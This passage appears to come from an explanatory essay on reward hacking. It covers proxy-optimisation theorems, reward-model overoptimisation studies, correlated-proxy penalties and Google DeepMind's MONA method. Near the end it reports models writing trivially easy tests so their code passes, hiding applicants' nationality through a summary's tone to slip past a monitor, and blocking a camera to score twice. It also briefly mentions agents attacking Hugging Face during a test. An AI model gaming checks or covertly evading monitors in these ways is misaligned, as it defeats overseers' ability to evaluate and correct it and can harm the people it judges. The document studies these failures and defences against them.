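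They prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest value there. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts, so it would not yet have settled.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy adds up only revenue and engagement, and no amount can be negative, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of only 14.1.

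The theorem assumes that more of one feature always leaves less for the others, which isn't true of everything a proxy omits. A dairy farmer who counts only milk can't sacrifice the herd's health completely, because sick cows give little milk. The features at risk are those that compete with the proxy, such as the calves' share of the milk.

### A worked example

Neth illustrates the model with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Their true value is $x + y$, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to

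$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone. An agent that fully pursues this proxy ends at $y = 0$ and $x = \log_2 19$, about 4.25, wherever it starts. Its starting point determines whether this is an improvement. The middle column of the table assumes that the agent leaves $y$ alone until it runs out of spare resources.

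| Starting state | Value at the start | Value when spare resources run out | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 3$, $y = 3$ | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| $x = 2$, $y = 2$ | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Once the spare resources run out, the agent can raise $x$ only by lowering $y$. Each exchange increases the proxy but yields less $x$ for the same loss of $y$ than the one before. At the best state, giving up a little beauty yields an equal amount of happiness. At $x = 4$ and $y = 2$, it yields a quarter as much, and near the end only a nineteenth.

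### When is the end worse than the start?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which pursuing a proxy must eventually do harm. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or lowers utility below that level. They prove that the condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If beauty could fall to −10, for example, the agent would end with a value of about −5.7.

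Neth objects that this condition is too weak in one way. It shows only what would happen if the omitted feature could fall far enough, and often it can't. His example satisfies the condition, yet the agent that starts with 2 of each feature ends slightly better off because beauty can't fall below zero. The agent would end worse off only if beauty could fall below about −0.26.

He also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If we replace the value $x + y$ with $1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$, which always lies between 0 and 1, the ranking of states stays the same. The agent does the same harm, but the condition no longer holds.

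Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires every best state to have some omitted feature above its minimum. Full pursuit of the proxy minimises all omitted features, so it can't reach a best state if this condition holds. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every possible state that minimises this feature is worse than the present one. If this condition holds, full pursuit of the proxy makes things worse. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both starting states, but Actual Balance holds only for the first, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

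Given the theorem about omitted features, assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion. But Actual Balance replaces an abstract condition with one people can judge. For example, a research department that counts publications can ask whether any number of papers would make up for none being significant. If no number would, and some of its papers are significant now, the department should expect to lose by maximising the count.

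### The price of finding the true goal

Even a harmful proxy may be worth using if the true goal is expensive to find. Neth compares the two costs by defining an ideal and an actual proxy loss:

$$\ell_{\text{ideal}} = \max_s u(s) - u(s^*) \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{actual}} = u(s_0) - u(s^*)$$

Here $u$ is the true utility, $s_0$ the starting state and $s^*$ the state that maximises the proxy. In the example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40. The actual loss is 1.75 from the first starting state and −0.25 (a gain) from the second.

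Finding and maximising the true utility is better than fully pursuing the proxy if it requires giving up no more than the ideal loss. So an agent should give up 2 units to learn how to measure beauty, but not 3. This comparison leaves out the option of pursuing the proxy only partway. An agent that starts with 2 of each feature and stops when its spare resources run out has a value of 6, only 0.64 below the best. If it can recognise when they run out, it should not give up even 2 units to learn the true utility.

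The theorems describe only where the agent ends up, so no one can use them to decide when to stop. An agent could lower the true value from its first step or raise it for decades. Neth also notes that the model leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour by others.

A small error in the proxy can also lead to a large loss. Marklund and colleagues prove this with an example in which the proxy's only error is a small reward for being in a state that is only a means to the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages about 0.1 per step. If the proxy wrongly gives 5 for every step spent in the intermediate state, the agent gets the most proxy reward by staying there forever, much like the agent that shuttled between two places to collect a bonus.

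### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might want a proxy that can be raised without ever lowering the final goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom.

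This proxy is safe if the robot cleans each room either fully or not at all. Raising the proxy then means cleaning at least one more of the rooms it counts, which makes up for neglecting the kitchen. A proxy that counted only the attic would be unsafe, because the robot could clean the attic and neglect the other two rooms.

The safe proxy becomes unsafe if the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. If it then switches to always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen, the proxy rises from 0.9 to 1, while the true value falls from 1.9 to 1.

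Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the final goal does or give every policy the same score. The bonuses that Ng and colleagues derived from potentials meet this condition because they leave the ranking unchanged, but any proxy that really simplifies the goal violates it.

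The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a biased coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one throughout. If the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is the same for all policies, some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. By adjusting the coin's bias, the agent can match either the true value or the proxy score of any other policy. Suppose matching the true value requires a 40% chance of the best policy, and matching the proxy score requires a 60% chance. A 50% chance then gives a higher true value than that policy but a lower proxy score, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy is unhackable, both matches must therefore require the same bias for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies alike.

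Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only those that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help. But if the agent has a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just the goal in another form.

This standard is much stricter than most designers need. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny and no learner would find either policy. The standard also counts policies that would serve the goal very well but score badly on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They accept that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often proxies fail.

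### How harder search finds the errors

How hard an agent can safely pursue an imperfect proxy depends partly on how rare the proxy's errors are. Suppose a language model writes several answers to a question and keeps the one that a scoring program rates highest. One answer in ten is excellent, with a true value of 1. One in a thousand is a trick answer that fools the program, with a true value of −1. The rest are worth 0. The program scores every answer at its true value except the trick answers, which it scores at 2.

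| Answers tried | Average score | Chance of keeping a trick answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.0% | 0.64 |
| 40 | 1.03 | 3.9% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 63% | −0.26 |

The score keeps rising with more tries, but the true value peaks at about 40. By then the search has almost certainly found an excellent answer, so further tries mostly find tricks that raise the score without improving the answer.

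Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a peak in real language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As in the main experiment by Razin and colleagues, they used a high-quality "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained the proxies on its judgements, then optimised against each proxy, either by keeping the best of many answers or by reinforcement learning. The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

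For reinforcement learning, the gold-standard score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this training. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it learned from. By this formula, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain has disappeared by the time $d$ is $e$, or about 2.7, times as large.

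Larger language models did better overall and gained less from the optimisation, but they over-optimised about as much as smaller ones. Their scores peaked at a similar distance, with a similar gap between the proxy and the gold standard. These experiments are four years old and used much weaker models than today's, so the shape of the curve matters more than the constants.

Some later methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation with these methods too. The formula used for over-optimisation with separate reward models fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve, though the paper measured quality by how often another language model, GPT-4, preferred the answers.

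### Staying near known behaviour

In the example with trick answers, the score has a 0.95 correlation with true value for a single answer, yet it is a poor guide for picking the best of a thousand. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this contrast. It starts from a base policy, such as the way people normally drive, and calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did. By this definition, the language model is hacking only if it tries more than about 600 answers, although its results start to decline after about 40.

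In one test, a few self-driving cars helped to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward was a short total commute, and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated under ordinary driving, but when an agent optimised speed alone, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. The same happened in simulations of pandemic control and blood-sugar regulation, and with a language model.

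Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from the base policy. Developers of language models already do this, usually by comparing how likely each action is under the two policies. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The two comparisons can give different results because a driver who turns the wheel slightly at one junction has changed very few actions but may end up in a different town.

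They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which reacts more strongly when rare behaviour becomes common:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is how often something happens under the base policy and $q_i$ how often under the new one. In the example, going from 40 answers to 1,000 roughly doubles the KL divergence, from 2.2 to 4.6. The chi-squared divergence rises from 9.5 to 400, almost entirely because of the trick answers. This may help to explain why Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold-standard score at a given distance.

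In all the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, penalising differences in the situations reached led to a higher true reward. Penalising differences in actions was hard to tune in some environments, because the penalty either failed to prevent hacking or also prevented most improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove how much the true reward must improve, at the least, if the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does:

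$$\text{improvement} \ge r P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation under the base policy and $P$ is the rise in the proxy. Both the improvement and $P$ are in standard deviations under the base policy. For 40 answers, $P$ is 3.02 and the guaranteed improvement is 2.68 standard deviations, or 0.81 in the units of the table. For 1,000 answers, the formula allows a fall of 0.36. The actual changes equal these bounds because this example is the worst case for its correlation.

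But the formula works only if the designer knows the correlation. A designer who checked 200 answers by hand would have an 82% chance of seeing no trick answers. If they saw none, the correlation would appear perfect, the penalty would disappear, and the formula would set no limit on the search.

Liu and colleagues train the agent to do well under the worst true reward that a given correlation with the proxy allows. In five environments, their method had better worst-case results than that of Laidlaw and colleagues. This is expected, since Liu and colleagues optimise for the worst case, but they also report higher and steadier average rewards across a wide range of correlations.

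An agent that stays close to a known base policy can't find very different behaviour, even if that behaviour is much better. If the base policy is poor, the agent can avoid hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, and still do badly.

### Stopping in time

A designer may be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse without knowing how good they are. Neth suggests pursuing the best available proxy until the true value starts to fall, then stopping and looking for a better one. In his example, an agent that starts with 2 of each feature and stops when its spare resources run out gains 2 of the possible 2.64.

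Detecting a decline in the true goal takes much less information than measuring the goal itself, but the decline has to show up in time. The trial of heart drugs could be stopped early because deaths are easy to count, but a school that drills pupils for tests may not see the effect on their curiosity for ten years. A designer also has to know what caused the decline. If a city's air gets worse while its government pursues a target for cycling, the target may have caused the decline, or the air might have become even worse without it.

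People could compare the language model's answers kept after 40 and 100 tries, but they would notice the rise in trick answers from 4% to nearly 10% only if they could recognise the tricks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) raise the same difficulty in *MONA* about penalties for leaving known behaviour. It is hard to choose how strong to make the penalty if nobody can detect the hacking it should prevent.

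### Changing and combining proxies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that leaves unchanged every feature that its proxy omits. A suitable proxy then rises and falls with the true utility, so raising it can only help. In Neth's example, the agent would raise happiness to 4, leave beauty at 2 and stop. This is difficult to achieve because the designer must protect features that nobody has listed.

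Another option is to change the proxy regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as how much a small increase in it adds to utility, divided by how much the increase costs:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

When happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness. If the designer switched the proxy to beauty at that point, the agent could trade happiness for beauty until the two were equal, which is the best possible state. With more features, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process reaches a best state if the designer always picks the most and least sensitive features for the proxy and the agent leaves the others alone. Their proof also requires that utility and cost change smoothly, and that each further increase in a feature adds less utility than the last and at least as much cost.

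Neth replies that a designer who could measure every feature, and how much each contributes, would hardly need a proxy. The method also depends on a cooperative robot. If the robot might destroy much of an omitted feature for a trivial gain in the proxy, the most the designer can guarantee is zero gain, by switching it off immediately.

Correcting one known fault in a proxy requires less knowledge, but it may not help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a correction for answer length, a simple feature that small models in particular relied on too much. The correction changed the results, but it didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

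A designer can also require good results on several proxies at once. Suppose a second program also scores the answers, each answer is judged by the lower of its two scores, and the model keeps the best one. If each program is fooled by one answer in a thousand, independently of the other, only one in a million fools both, and the chance of keeping a trick answer after 1,000 tries falls from 63% to 0.1%. But if a fifth of the answers that fool one program also fool the other, the chance is still 18%. Programs trained on the same human judgements may well share mistakes, and Neth points out that even a large set of proxies can omit something nobody can measure.

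### One step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove the incentive for one kind of reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that earn reward only in combination. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have detected. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward teaches the agent to disable the sensor.

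Their method, MONA, rewards each action only for what is known at the time. In state $s$, the agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. As with the points that guided the essay writer, the agent doesn't need to look ahead because someone else has done so. It can do without a causal model only to the extent that the overseer has a good one.

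In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another when its program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored high but wrote bad programs. With MONA, passing the tests earned no credit for the earlier step of writing them, so training no longer favored easy tests. The model's score was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

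In another test, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through the summary's tone. In one case, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but cast doubt on the same finances when the applicant was English. A model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

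The third test was a small grid where an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published data for this test and replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples:

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
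|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so we can't infer much from the bottom row about what a learned overseer could achieve. The agent may also have trained too little to learn to cheat.

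MONA doesn't prevent hacking within a single step. In the programming test, the model could still write a program that recognised the expected test cases and printed the right answers. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

The overseer must also base approval on what they expect to happen, not on what happened. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the results when a fixed copy of the model completed each loan decision. The model that wrote the summaries soon learned to influence the copy through tone, and the discrimination by nationality returned.

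An overseer can also reject a good plan because it is unfamiliar. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback outweighed MONA's benefits for the systems of early 2025, because people could usually detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They recommended MONA mainly for more capable systems. In 2026 agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so developers may already have some systems for which MONA's benefits outweigh this drawback.
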